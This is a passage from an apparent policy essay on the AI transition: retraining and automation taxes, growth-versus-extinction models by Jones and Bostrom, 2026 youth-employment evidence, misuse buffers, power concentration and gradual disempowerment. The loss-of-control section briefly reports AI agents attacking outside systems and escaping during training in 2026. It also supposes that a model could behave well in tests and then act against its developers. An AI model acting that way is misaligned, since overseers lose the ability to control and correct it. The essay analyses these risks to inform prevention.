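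Other retraining has done much worse. The Workforce Investment Act of 1998 funded a general programme for job seekers, including workers who had lost their jobs for reasons other than trade. In a randomised trial at 28 local agencies, Kenneth Fortson and colleagues (2017) found that offering people money for training as well as job-search help did not raise their earnings over the next 30 months. Many people in the comparison group found training elsewhere, which may explain part of the result, and 30 months may be too short for a long course to raise earnings. Still, it would be unwise to assume that retraining usually works as well as it did in Hyman's study.

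Retraining can also lose money if AI soon automates the new occupation. If a course costs $40,000 in fees and lost pay and raises earnings by $8,000 a year, the new occupation has to last at least five years for the worker to break even. Wage insurance doesn't require anyone to guess which occupations will last, but it only helps people who can find some job.

### When firms automate too quickly

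If governments could fully compensate everyone who lost a job, there would be little reason to slow automation for the workers' sake. Several economists have worked out what governments should do when they can't.

Beraja and Zorzi (2024), in *Inefficient Automation*, study workers who take time to find a new occupation and cannot borrow enough to live on in the meantime. A firm automates until a little more automation would no longer pay for itself. Written as a sum over years, the condition is

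Σ *Q*<sub>*t*</sub> × Δ<sub>*t*</sub> = 0

where Δ<sub>*t*</sub> is the extra output in year *t*, after costs, and *Q*<sub>*t*</sub> is today's value of a dollar received in that year. Market interest rates determine *Q*<sub>*t*</sub>, and in this model they reflect the preferences of workers whose jobs are safe:

*Q*<sub>*t*</sub> = e<sup>−ρ*t*</sup> × *u*′(*c*<sub>*t*</sub>) / *u*′(*c*<sub>0</sub>)

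Here ρ is impatience, *c* is what these workers consume, and *u*′(*c*) is the benefit they get from one more dollar. Displaced workers consume very little now and expect to consume more later, so they place an unusually high value on a dollar now relative to a dollar later.

For example, suppose the benefit of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to consumption, and ignore impatience. A secure worker consumes $50,000 in both periods, so values a later dollar as much as a dollar now. A displaced worker consumes $30,000 now and $45,000 later, so a later dollar is worth only 67 cents now. Suppose the firm approves an investment that costs $1 of income at first and yields $1.20 later. A displaced worker who bears the cost and gets the return values that return at only 80 cents, and would rather the firm had waited.

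Beraja and Zorzi fitted a richer version of the model to American data. Without intervention, half of the automation happens within 16 years. The best policy stretches this to 22 years with a tax on automation that starts at about 5%, rises to 7% over a decade and disappears by about year 25. Displaced workers gain the equivalent of 0.80% of their consumption, or $400 for someone who spends $50,000 a year. Workers in safe occupations lose 0.19% ($95) and new generations lose 0.08% ($40). The total benefit to society is 0.20%, which is worthwhile but fairly small.

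This result depends on displaced workers being unable to borrow freely. If they could, or if the government could give them enough money at the right time, the efficiency argument for slowing automation would disappear. Beraja and Zorzi acknowledge that AI that processes language tends to affect better-paid people, who can borrow more easily, so their argument may be weaker for AI than for industrial robots. It would also be weaker if displaced workers' earnings never recovered, because they would still be poorer but would have no higher future income to borrow against.

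They calculate that a wage supplement worth about $20,000 to the average displaced worker would help these workers as much as the tax does. They consider this expensive, since it would cost far more than Trade Adjustment Assistance. But giving $20,000 to a million people a year would cost $20 billion, less than a tenth of a percent of American national income, so the obstacle seems to be mainly political.

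*Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2022) supports a similar policy for a different reason. In its model, older routine workers can no longer switch occupations, while young people choose their skills knowing what robots can do. The government wants to reduce inequality but has only imperfect taxes to do it with. A tax on robots helps routine workers by keeping up demand for their labor, though it reduces output somewhat. The best tax falls to zero once the older workers retire. Like the dockers' fund of 1960, it protects people who chose a trade before they could know what would happen to it. The result depends on the government valuing equality and on young people choosing their skills well. If AI changes so quickly that a 20-year-old can't predict which skills will be useful at 30, the case for protection would not end when the older workers retire.

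*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) concerns firms instead of borrowers. In its model, workers are also customers, so each layoff reduces spending on every firm's products. Suppose one of ten equal firms saves $10,000 by automating a worker's job, and the worker's lost spending costs each of the ten firms $2,000 in profit. The firm gains $8,000, but the industry as a whole loses $10,000. Every firm can foresee this, yet each still does better by automating. The basic version assumes that wages are fixed and that shareholders don't spend their extra profits on the same products. If shareholders did, much of the lost spending would return. The paper relaxes the assumption about shareholders in an extension.

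Automation can also harm people who have not started work yet. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) describes novices who learn by working for experts. When machines can do the novices' tasks, the best experts hire fewer of them, and the rest train under less skilled people. Output rises at first, but as expertise declines it may fall below what it would have been without the automation. Most of that later loss falls on other people, so experts may automate even when the loss exceeds the gain. The hiring freeze in the opening example is therefore sensible if the occupation will disappear completely, but if the world will still need senior lawyers, somebody has to keep training junior ones.

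Some of these models produce extreme results. In *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026), firms automate to a level of 0.526, while the policy target is zero. That target depends on the weights given to different social aims and on assumptions about how automation affects skills and capital depreciation. A target of no automation at all probably reflects the model's weights more than what governments should do.

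Nobody knows how easily workers will move between tasks in a world of very capable AI. *GATE* (2025), a model built for AI that could automate most of the economy, covers only the two extremes. In one, workers move instantly to any task that machines can't yet do, and in the other they can never move. Compensation and retraining could help mainly in the intermediate cases, which the paper proposes to add later.

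### Adopting a technology that may do lasting damage

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models a technology that might cause harm beyond lost jobs, for example through misuse. In the model, society does not know at first whether the technology is dangerous. If a disaster occurs, an industry that has adopted the technology may be unable to stop using it.

Rearranging the formula in Acemoglu and Lensman's online appendix gives a fairly intuitive rule. An industry should adopt the technology now if

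α − *o* ≥ *p* × [*o* / (ρ − *g*<sub>O</sub>) − (α − δ) / (ρ − *g*<sub>N</sub>)]

The left side is this year's gain, the new technology's output α minus the old one's output *o*. On the right, *p* is the yearly chance of a disaster that traps the industry with the new technology. The bracket is the loss from being trapped, which is the long-run value of returning to the old technology minus the value of continuing with the new one while it does damage δ each year. ρ is the discount rate, and *g*<sub>O</sub> and *g*<sub>N</sub> are the growth rates of the old and new technologies.

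Suppose the old technology produces 100 a year and grows at 1%, the new one produces 120 and grows at 2%, and the discount rate is 5%. Let *p* be 0.5%, the product of a 50% chance that the technology is dangerous, a 2% yearly chance of disaster if it is, and a 50% chance that the industry can't switch back. The industry should adopt now if the damage after a disaster would start below 165 a year. If the new technology grows at 4% instead, this limit falls to 135. The industry should be more cautious when the technology grows faster, because the damage grows with it and continues if the industry can't switch back.

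The harmless uses should therefore come first. As years pass without a disaster, people become more confident that the technology is safe, and more industries can adopt it. Adoption starts slowly and usually accelerates. Firms left to themselves adopt too quickly if other people bear part of the damage.

The economist Joshua Gans (2024) objects to the way society learns in this model. He argues that if people discover harms mostly by using AI, they learn little by waiting, and faster adoption may be better because it reveals problems sooner, especially when they can reverse the decision. Each argument seems right for different harms. A hospital is likely to learn how a diagnostic tool fails by trying it on a few wards. Releasing a model to find out whether it can help someone build a biological weapon would be reckless, and laboratory tests can answer part of that question before release.

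### Directing innovation towards workers

Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz consider changing which technologies people develop. INET's *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation* contrasts self-driving vehicles, which could eliminate millions of driving jobs, with assistants that guide less skilled workers through complicated tasks. According to *Steering Technological Progress* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2025), an innovation is better for workers if it makes their labour more useful, if labour is a large part of the cost of the goods it affects, and if the workers it helps are relatively poor.

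Slides by Korinek (2020) give a simple version. A planner chooses the technology *A* that maximises

θ<sub>L</sub> log *w*<sub>L</sub> + θ<sub>K</sub> log *w*<sub>K</sub>

where *w*<sub>L</sub> and *w*<sub>K</sub> are the incomes of workers and capital owners, and the two θs are the weights the planner gives them. Suppose workers earn 60 and owners earn 40. A replacement technology would change this to 57 and 48, while an assistive technology would raise both incomes by 4%, to 62.4 and 41.6. If the weights add up to one, the planner prefers the assistant once the weight on workers exceeds about 0.61.

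But the replacement technology produces more in total, 105 against 104. If the government could transfer money without waste, it could take 5.5 from the owners, and both groups would be better off than with the assistant. Transfers usually waste something, because taxes discourage work and investment and officials have to run the scheme. In this example, if more than about 16% of the money is lost, the government can no longer match the assistant's result for both groups. This is why Korinek and Stiglitz (2026) find that steering is more valuable when the safety net is less efficient.

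They also identify a limit to steering that matters a great deal for transformative AI. As machines reduce the value of labour, steering at first becomes more useful, but past some point it becomes less useful and governments should rely more on redistribution. There is little reason to pay for technology that raises the productivity of workers whom machines can replace far more cheaply. Steering should then aim more at improving people's lives than at raising their productivity.

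In practice, a planner also has to recognise in advance which technologies will assist workers rather than replace them. An AI assistant that helps a junior accountant today may collect the data used to automate the accountant's job in five years.

### What a year of delay costs

If AI adds one percentage point to annual growth, delaying it by a year leaves income about 1% lower in every later year. If it adds half a point, the world loses nearly $600 billion a year at today's income. If it adds ten points, the loss is about a tenth of everything people would have earned. The estimated cost of delay therefore depends mostly on how much growth one expects from AI.

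Stanford economist Charles Jones expects AI to raise growth less at first than many AI developers do. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) argues that production is a chain of tasks whose weakest links limit its speed. Suppose developing a drug takes ten steps of a year each. If AI makes five of them instant, the drug still takes five years, so development is only twice as fast. To make it ten times as fast, AI would have to make nine steps instant. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) summarises the implication in its title. An earlier model by Jones and Christopher Tonetti allows explosive growth, but only after about 75 years, according to Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance.

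Jones also warns that weak links could make the risks arrive sooner, because breaking one link can stop the whole chain. A model excellent at hacking might damage the financial system years before AI has automated enough other work to make everyone rich. If he is right, a short delay now would give up relatively little growth and might prevent a lot of harm.

### How Jones weighs growth against extinction

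In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones asks how long people should run an AI that raises growth to 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Running it for another year is worthwhile as long as a year of life is worth less than ten times annual consumption, because the 10% gain in consumption is ten times the 1% risk of death. Jones starts from an estimate that Americans value a year of life at about six times their annual consumption, which is below that threshold.

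As people get richer, they value a year of life more, and when they should stop depends on how quickly this happens. With logarithmic utility, where every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, the value of a year rises from six to ten only after consumption has grown 55-fold. This takes 40 years and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction, according to a talk by Jones (Markus Academy, 2023). If extra consumption loses its value somewhat faster (a risk-aversion coefficient of 2 instead of 1), the value of a year reaches ten after consumption has risen by only 57%, so people should stop after four and a half years, with a total extinction risk of about 4%.

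Very few people could say with confidence which of these describes them, so the model can't be used to settle how much risk is acceptable. Jones says his results are neither predictions nor recommendations (Stanford GSB Insights, 2024).

If AI also cures diseases and halves the death rate, even quite risk-averse people in the model would accept about a 25% chance of extinction. This is because another decade of good health is still worth a lot to people who would gain little from buying more things.

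Spending money on safety may be better than either stopping AI development or continuing as before. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from what people already pay to avoid small risks of death, which implies that avoiding a 1% risk is worth about $100,000 per person. He finds that spending at least 1% of national income a year (roughly $300 billion in the United States) on reducing AI risk is justified in most of his scenarios, even ignoring the benefits to future generations. The result depends on whether the spending reduces the risk, which is hard to know in advance.

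### How Bostrom weighs the deaths that delay would allow

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2026) measures the benefit in lives instead of consumption. He notes that 170,000 people die every day and that a superintelligence might learn to prevent most of these deaths. He supposes that people now have 40 years left on average, and would have 1,400 if medicine could keep their death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching a superintelligence that has a probability *x* of killing everyone then raises life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk below 97%. If successful AI would add only 20 years, the limit is 33%.

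This compares launching immediately with never launching. In a more useful calculation, Bostrom assumes that safety research reduces the risk each year and works out how long to wait before launching. The table shows some results from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Yearly reduction in risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
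| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The reductions are proportional, so a 10% reduction takes a risk of 20% to 18%. Waiting is often pointless if progress is very slow, and the wait is short if progress is very fast. The length of the wait also depends heavily on how much people care about the distant future. If they discount later years by 3% annually, the wait in the top row becomes 29 years for a starting risk of 50% and 76 years for one of 80%, because the extra centuries of life lose most of their value.

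The model's assumptions imply a simple rule for when to stop waiting. Let *m*<sub>0</sub> be the yearly death rate before launch, *m*<sub>1</sub> the rate after a successful launch, and *s* the rate at which the risk falls. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>) / (*s* + *m*<sub>0</sub>)

Bostrom assumes 40 years of remaining life per person, which implies a death rate of 2.5% a year. If safety research cuts the risk that AI kills everyone by 10% a year, the rule in his model is to launch the AI once that risk has fallen to about 19%.

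The 2.5% annual death rate is too high for the next few years. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, which is less than 0.8% of the world's population because many people are young. Putting that rate into the same formula lowers the acceptable risk from 19% to about 6%. The people alive today will die at a higher rate as they age, so the right rate for this model is between 0.8% and 2.5%. But with a starting risk of 20%, using that rate would probably still mean waiting several years instead of eight months.

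An even more important assumption is that only people already alive count. By a rough count of lives, a one-year delay that leads to 62 million deaths is worthwhile if it reduces the risk of extinction by about 0.8 percentage points. If the future could contain a hundred times as many people as the present and their lives count equally, a reduction of less than 0.01 points is enough. Bostrom says he is leaving out future generations, and he argued in 2003 that including them could justify very long delays. In *Full Speed Ahead*, Häggström calls the case for acceleration in Bostrom's newer paper abhorrent. Even someone who cares only about the living could object that a few developers would be accepting the risk for billions of people who had not agreed to it.

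Bostrom often favours developing advanced AI quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before wide deployment, because he expects safety research to be most productive once researchers can study the finished system. This requires the leading developer to stop when its technology is most valuable and its rivals are closest, which may be harder than slowing down earlier. He also notes that a pause could backfire, for example if computing power accumulates while training is on hold and causes a sudden jump in capabilities afterwards, or if work moves to military projects that outsiders can't inspect.

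These losses come from delaying advanced AI as a whole. A tax on replacing clerks would postpone very little of the medical progress that Bostrom cares about, since a company could avoid the tax by using its AI for research. Conversely, the proposals for pacing frontier AI would do little for clerks whom existing models can replace.

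## Which harms of the AI transition can be avoided

No single policy would prevent all the harms that people expect from AI. AI could put people out of work, help criminals break into computers or make viruses, and escape its developers' control. It could also concentrate wealth and power, slowly reduce people's influence over their own institutions, and make skills they value worthless. Some of these harms would follow from what AI can do, some from how quickly it arrives, and some from what governments fail to do about it. The harms also differ in how much time is left to act on them.

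### Lost jobs and earnings

As of late 2026, economists have found no general loss of jobs to AI, but they disagree about whether it is already keeping young people out of work.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses ADP payroll records covering between 3.5 and 5 million American workers a month, and ranks occupations by how much of the work a language model could do. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds in the two most exposed fifths of occupations fell by about 11%, while the number in other occupations grew by about 10%. This left 19% fewer young workers in the exposed occupations than if their number had grown at the same rate as in the others. A year earlier, the shortfall was 15%.

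Experienced workers show no such gap. Employers have mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing the ones they had, and the decline is largest where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help with them. Young workers have lost ground in jobs that rely on knowledge from textbooks and manuals, while experienced workers have gained in jobs that rely on knowledge learned through practice.

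This is roughly what one would expect if AI were replacing beginners, but it doesn't prove that AI is the cause. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* that the gap shrinks when they account for education and is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. Iscenko and Millet (2026), two Google economists, call the AI explanation flawed. A team at the University of Pittsburgh found that exposed occupations were already declining early in 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, according to the Chinese technology site ITHome. Higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom could explain a decline that began then, but they don't explain very well why the gap was still widening in 2026.

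*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found that unemployment among recent American graduates in the summer of 2026 was not significantly higher than in earlier summers, even after adding graduates who said they wanted a job but whom the official figures leave out.

Evidence from other countries is just as mixed. In Germany, the ifo Institute found that full-time employment of 20- to 24-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 14% since 2022, while total employment in those occupations grew by 1.8% (reported in etailment's *KI-nahe Berufe*, 2026). But *KI als Jobkiller für Berufseinsteiger?* (Ketheeswaran, 2026) describes the effect on younger Germans as growing but still small. Eurofound, an EU agency, studied all 27 member states and could not confirm that AI had hurt young people disproportionately (reported in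 Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada*, 2026).

HeadTopics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* reports that the hiring rate for young people in Canada fell from 4% to 3.3% in the jobs least exposed to AI, but only from 3.2% to 3% in jobs where AI could more easily replace them. This is a good reason not to blame AI for every bad year for young workers. Overall, a modest effect on entry-level hiring seems likely, and a large effect on total employment so far seems very unlikely.

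Slow adoption by firms is probably one reason. By the Census measure, only about 22% of American firms use AI, and using it does not transform a firm straight away. *Generative AI*, by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, finds that French firms that use AI intensively do not differ significantly from other firms in total employment, although permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations. ITHome reports that a study of 25,000 Danish workers found that AI saved them less than 3% of their working time and had no measurable effect on their pay or hours. At Anthropic, by contrast, the share of beginners among new technical staff has fallen from 27% to 9% since early 2025. The company admits that it is an unusual employer, but other software firms may follow.

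### What could happen to jobs by 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper for Anthropic, works out three possible futures for the American economy without assigning them probabilities. The table uses figures from Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, with each group's income calculated from its share of GDP.

| United States in 2030 | Modest change | Substantial change | Extreme change |
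|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | $34.1 trillion | $36.3 trillion | $44.4 trillion |
| Gain compared with no AI | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
| Income of workers | $20.3 trillion | $20.4 trillion | $20.1 trillion |
| Income of capital owners | $13.8 trillion | $15.9 trillion | $24.3 trillion |

Workers as a group earn about $20 trillion in every scenario, and nearly all the additional income goes to owners of capital. In the extreme scenario, pay in cognitive jobs (management, professional, sales and office work) is 11.5% lower than it would have been without AI, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Pay in other jobs is 34% higher, because richer people and firms want more builders and nurses than there are.

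The model's assumptions about people who change occupation are optimistic. In the model, a programmer who becomes an electrician immediately earns an electrician's full wage, whereas the displaced workers in Pennsylvania were still earning about 25% less after six years. The model also leaves out the fall in spending when people lose their incomes, as Fortune (2026) pointed out, and any rapid progress in robotics.

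Even so, widespread poverty in the extreme scenario would be a failure of policy. Capital owners receive $10.5 trillion a year more than in the modest scenario. Taxing a tenth of that would provide about $50,000 a year each for some 20 million unemployed people. Owners would try to avoid the tax, but a government that lost half of the revenue could still pay each person about $25,000 a year.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei warned that lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology", because AI can replace human thinking so broadly. He wants governments to slow the losses with wage insurance and tax incentives for employers who keep their staff, and to provide long-term income support if demand for labour falls permanently. Fortune (2026) reports that Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, sees no significant effect of AI on the American labour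 market so far. These views are compatible, since Amodei is mostly talking about systems that do not exist yet.

In the same month, Anthropic (2026) published a policy framework in which the response depends on the unemployment rate. At about 5%, governments would prepare. At about 10%, they would extend unemployment benefits, and Anthropic would support rules on how quickly firms may displace workers, provided the rules applied to every firm. If unemployment rose above historical peaks, the country would need new taxes and perhaps a universal basic income.

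A policy triggered by rising unemployment could start too late. The hand-loom weavers lost much of their pay while most of them still had work, and a graduate who stays at university because nobody is hiring does not count as unemployed. Anthropic suggests also watching wages and labour force participation, and the hiring rate for people under 25 would be a sensible addition.

AI's capabilities largely determine which skills lose their value. How long people go without work depends mainly on the pace of the transition, and how poor they become depends mainly on policy. Governments could therefore prevent most of the poverty and some of the unemployment. Korinek and colleagues' scenarios differ little before 2028, so the United States probably has until about the end of 2027 to restore wage insurance and fix its benefit systems, which took months to deliver emergency payments in many states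 during the pandemic. It is starting late because, according to Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026), AI's effect on workers was barely on the federal agenda before 2026.

### Misuse and the adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, thinks governments cannot keep a dangerous AI capability scarce for long. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she points out that the computing needed for a given level of performance keeps falling, so something that needs one of the world's largest clusters today may run on a good laptop in a couple of years. A government can supervise a few companies at the frontier, but supervising everyone with a gaming computer would require very intrusive surveillance.

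She proposes making better use of the adaptation buffer, the time between when a dangerous capability appears at the frontier, or researchers can clearly see it coming, and when almost anyone can get it. During that time, software companies can fix flaws, suppliers of synthetic DNA can screen their orders, and governments can stockpile masks. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues had already recommended this kind of preparation in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), because controlling who has a capability gets harder as more developers can build it.

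The buffer before open models catch up with closed ones seems to be months long. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. Most of the best open models are Chinese, so the seven-month gap between Chinese and American models is another rough guide. These averages cover many skills, so the lag in hacking or virology could be quite different.

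Suppose a hospital needs 12 months to replace its old software, and open models will be able to break into that software seven months after the best closed model can. If the hospital starts work when the closed model gains this ability, it will be exposed to attacks using open models for five months. If researchers predict the ability six months before it appears and the hospital starts then, it will finish a month before open models can break in. Good forecasting can therefore protect the hospital as much as delaying a release would, without requiring anyone to give up a useful product.

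Much of the harm from cyberattacks comes from the pace of the transition, since defenders who get new models before attackers do can use them to find and fix flaws. Software makers and the operators of hospitals and power grids could prevent much of this harm, but they have little time. Amodei treats Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR tested in March 2026, as proof that AI can threaten critical infrastructure. If the seven-month lag of open models also applies to hacking, they will be about as capable at it as Mythos Preview around the end of 2026.

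Biological threats are harder to defend against than software threats. A company can release a software fix overnight, but developing a vaccine and vaccinating a country takes many months even when everything goes well. Amodei also thinks attackers have a stronger advantage over defenders in biology than in computing. Toner believed in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens. A buffer of seven months is probably enough to introduce DNA screening, but not to prepare hospitals or vaccines properly.

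Some biological harm may therefore be avoidable only if developers, including those in China, withhold the relevant capabilities from open models. This is a form of nonproliferation, which Toner accepts as a temporary measure to lengthen the buffer. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute warns that extraordinary government intervention has serious downsides, and notes that controls on nuclear weapons were enforceable partly because bombs need enriched uranium. This is a strong argument against restricting a capability forever, but a much weaker one against delaying it for a year while countries build up their defences.

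### Accidents and loss of control

Existing institutions can often respond when an AI system harms people by mistake. In October 2023 a driverless taxi operated by Cruise dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. California suspended Cruise's permits within weeks, and Cruise's owner, General Motors, gave up the taxi business the following year. Regulators, courts and customers all had reason to act, and the fleet was small enough for the state to stop it. Companies can avoid most such accidents by testing their systems in a few places before using them everywhere.

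Loss of control would mean that an AI system acted against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they could not stop it. Current models sometimes act against their developers' wishes, as when agents attacked outside computer systems in the summer of 2026, but the developers could still shut those agents down. Toner does not expect adaptation to help much with this risk, because people have long experience with criminals who have better tools but none with machines more capable than themselves.

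Amodei's June essay proposed that qualified outsiders test the most powerful models for loss of control and three other dangers, and that the government be able to block a model that fails. Tests before release would come too late for loss of control, because the agents that got out that summer were still in training or under evaluation. His November proposals address this better because they also cover training and internal use.

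Only the developers, and governments with authority over them, could prevent a loss of control, and they would have to act before a developer builds a model that can resist being shut down. Nobody knows when that would be, so a deadline based on measured capabilities makes more sense than a fixed date.

### Concentration of wealth and power

In the extreme scenario, owners of capital would become far richer, partly because machines would do work that people now do for wages. Inequality between households would depend on who owned the machines and how governments taxed them.

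Anthropic wants every American to have an investment account, partly funded with shares in AI companies, and wants to start the accounts before the disruption is visible. Anthropic is right that starting early matters, but the accounts would grow slowly. Someone who received $1,000 a year from 2026 and earned 5% a year would have about $4,300 after four years and $33,000 after 20. If the extreme scenario arrived by 2030, the accounts would cover a month or two of lost salary. A large initial grant of shares would help more, but someone would have to pay for it.

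The misuse of political power is more worrying. In August 1991 Soviet special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup they were supposed to support collapsed. Amodei fears that an army of autonomous drones would not refuse such an order. He wants courts and legislatures, as well as commanders, to oversee these weapons, and he wants to ban their use inside the United States. He would also stop the government from buying citizens' personal data in bulk for AI to analyse, and give anyone in a legal dispute with the government access to AI as capable as the government's own.

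These rules are fairly modest, their benefit could be enormous, and legislatures could pass them now. Passing them later would be much harder, because a government that already had an obedient automated army could ignore them. Legislatures therefore need to pass them well before the danger is obvious.

Amodei accepts that AI companies could also become too powerful, and offers Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission, as one check. A check that a company designs for itself is better than none but can't replace outside regulation. He also wants democracies to share advanced chips with each other and deny them to adversaries, which might keep dictators weaker but would give even more power to the countries and companies that already lead.

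### Slow diffusion and gradual disempowerment

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI could matter as much as electricity yet spread slowly and stay under human control. After a method is invented, companies have to turn it into reliable products, customers have to adopt them, and organisations have to rearrange their work. Factories needed about forty years to get most of the benefit from electric motors, because owners had to redesign whole buildings around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to spread too, especially where mistakes are dangerous, and they expect many people's jobs to shift to supervising it.

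If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, problems will appear while they are small, and societies will have time to correct them. The two therefore favor resilience, meaning a better ability to absorb and repair harm, over strict limits on who may build AI.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes a harm that might never look like a problem that needs correcting. People could become unable to change how their society runs even if every AI system works as its owner intended. Firms and governments look after people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and that reason weakens if AI fills these roles more cheaply. A bank might let AI approve its loans because its competitors do. A government might come to depend on taxes from a few AI companies and listen to them more than to voters. Newspapers and entertainers might use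 AI to work out what people should see. When people lose influence in one area, they find it harder to defend their influence in the others, because a company that no longer needs workers can still pay lobbyists.

The two views conflict less than they seem to. Slow diffusion gives people time to respond, but they also need identifiable failures to learn from. Aviation became safe partly because investigators studied every crash. Gradual disempowerment might take fifty years without producing a comparable failure, so a slow pace alone would not prevent it.

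The evidence from 2026 mostly supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view of the economy as a whole. AI models have improved extremely quickly, but most firms still don't use them and total employment has hardly changed. Their view fits AI laboratories much less well. ITHome reports that by August 2026 Anthropic's AI agents were spending six times as many hours on tasks as its employees worked. AI can evidently spread quickly where work is already digital and mistakes are easy to fix, as is the case in most AI research.

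There is little evidence yet for gradual disempowerment. Voters still have influence, since Amodei credits a public backlash with making politicians more willing to regulate. But the tax system shows how the process could begin. Personal income and payroll taxes, which fall mostly on wages, provide more than four-fifths of the American federal government's revenue, and Anthropic's policy framework notes that the country taxes labour more heavily than capital. If workers' share of income fell from 60% to 45%, as in the extreme scenario, the government would have to raise much of its revenue from other sources.

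One reasonable objection to Kulveit and colleagues is that pensioners have a great deal of political influence in most rich democracies, although few of them work. But they won their votes and pensions when governments needed their labour. Norway was similarly a stable democracy long before it found oil in 1969, and it put much of the oil money into a public fund. Several countries that found oil under autocratic rulers have remained autocracies, with governments that could ignore their citizens.

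This suggests that people could keep their influence if they secured legal rights and a share of the wealth while their work was still valuable. Legislatures would have to do most of this, since no single company could. Measuring the problem would be a start. Governments could publish how much of their revenue comes from wages, and large organisations could report how often their staff overrule AI recommendations.

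### Lost skills and roles

Doctors can lose skills while AI is helping them. A 2025 study of four Polish clinics compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after the clinics began using it to spot growths that can become cancer. Doctors found at least one such growth in 28% of patients before and 22% after. The study did not assign doctors at random, so something else may have caused the drop, but loss of practice is a plausible explanation. A clinic could reduce the risk by requiring doctors to do some examinations without AI. American aviation regulators similarly advised airlines in 2013 to have pilots fly by hand more often.

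A shortage of trained people could take years to notice. If a software engineer needs ten years to become an expert, a company that stops hiring beginners in 2026 won't miss them until about 2036. It would then need another ten years to train replacements. This harm comes from policy and incentives, because when a company stops training beginners, most of the loss falls on other firms. Governments or professional bodies could prevent it by subsidising training places now, though the money would be wasted if AI could also do senior engineers' work by 2036.

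People also value being needed, and no job training scheme can protect that. Amodei points out that people still devote their lives to chess although computers play it far better. That is encouraging, but very few of them earn a living from it. A translator who loved her work may continue it as a hobby, but nobody would depend on her. This loss follows from the technology. Slower change could spare people near the end of their careers, but it would not preserve the role for their children.

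### Where the classification is in dispute

Economists cannot yet say whether job loss from AI would be a temporary shock or a permanent fall in demand for labour. That depends on whether new work appears that people can do better or more cheaply than machines. If it does, retraining and a slower transition would prevent much of the harm. Otherwise, they would only delay it, and displaced workers would need income support. Governments could find out which is happening by following displaced workers for several years in the tax records they already collect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues' figures show which groups are missing from jobs exposed to AI, but not how those people are doing elsewhere.

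For biological misuse, the main unknown is how much a model helps a novice do real laboratory work. Written tests can't measure this, because growing a virus takes practical skill that people rarely write down. Researchers could give a current model to some novices but not others, then compare how well the two groups grow a harmless virus. If the model made little difference, there would be more time to prepare than we would expect from the models' test scores.

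People who want to pace AI and people who want to stop it disagree partly about whether safety results on today's models will hold for much more capable ones. If the results hold, loss of control is a risk of moving too fast, and another year or two of research could greatly reduce it. If a model that behaves well in every test could still act against its developers once it was strong enough, the danger would come from the technology itself, and the only reliable way to avoid it would be not to build such a model. Researchers can partly test this by checking whether methods that worked on one generation of models still work on the next.

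Whether gradual disempowerment is avoidable depends on whether people can keep political power after their labour has lost its economic value. No country has been in that position. The closest comparisons are rough ones: oil states, many of which rely little on taxing their citizens' work, and pensioners, who can still vote after they stop working. Direct evidence would arrive only after people had lost much of their bargaining power, which is a reason to protect voting rights and spread ownership of capital beforehand.
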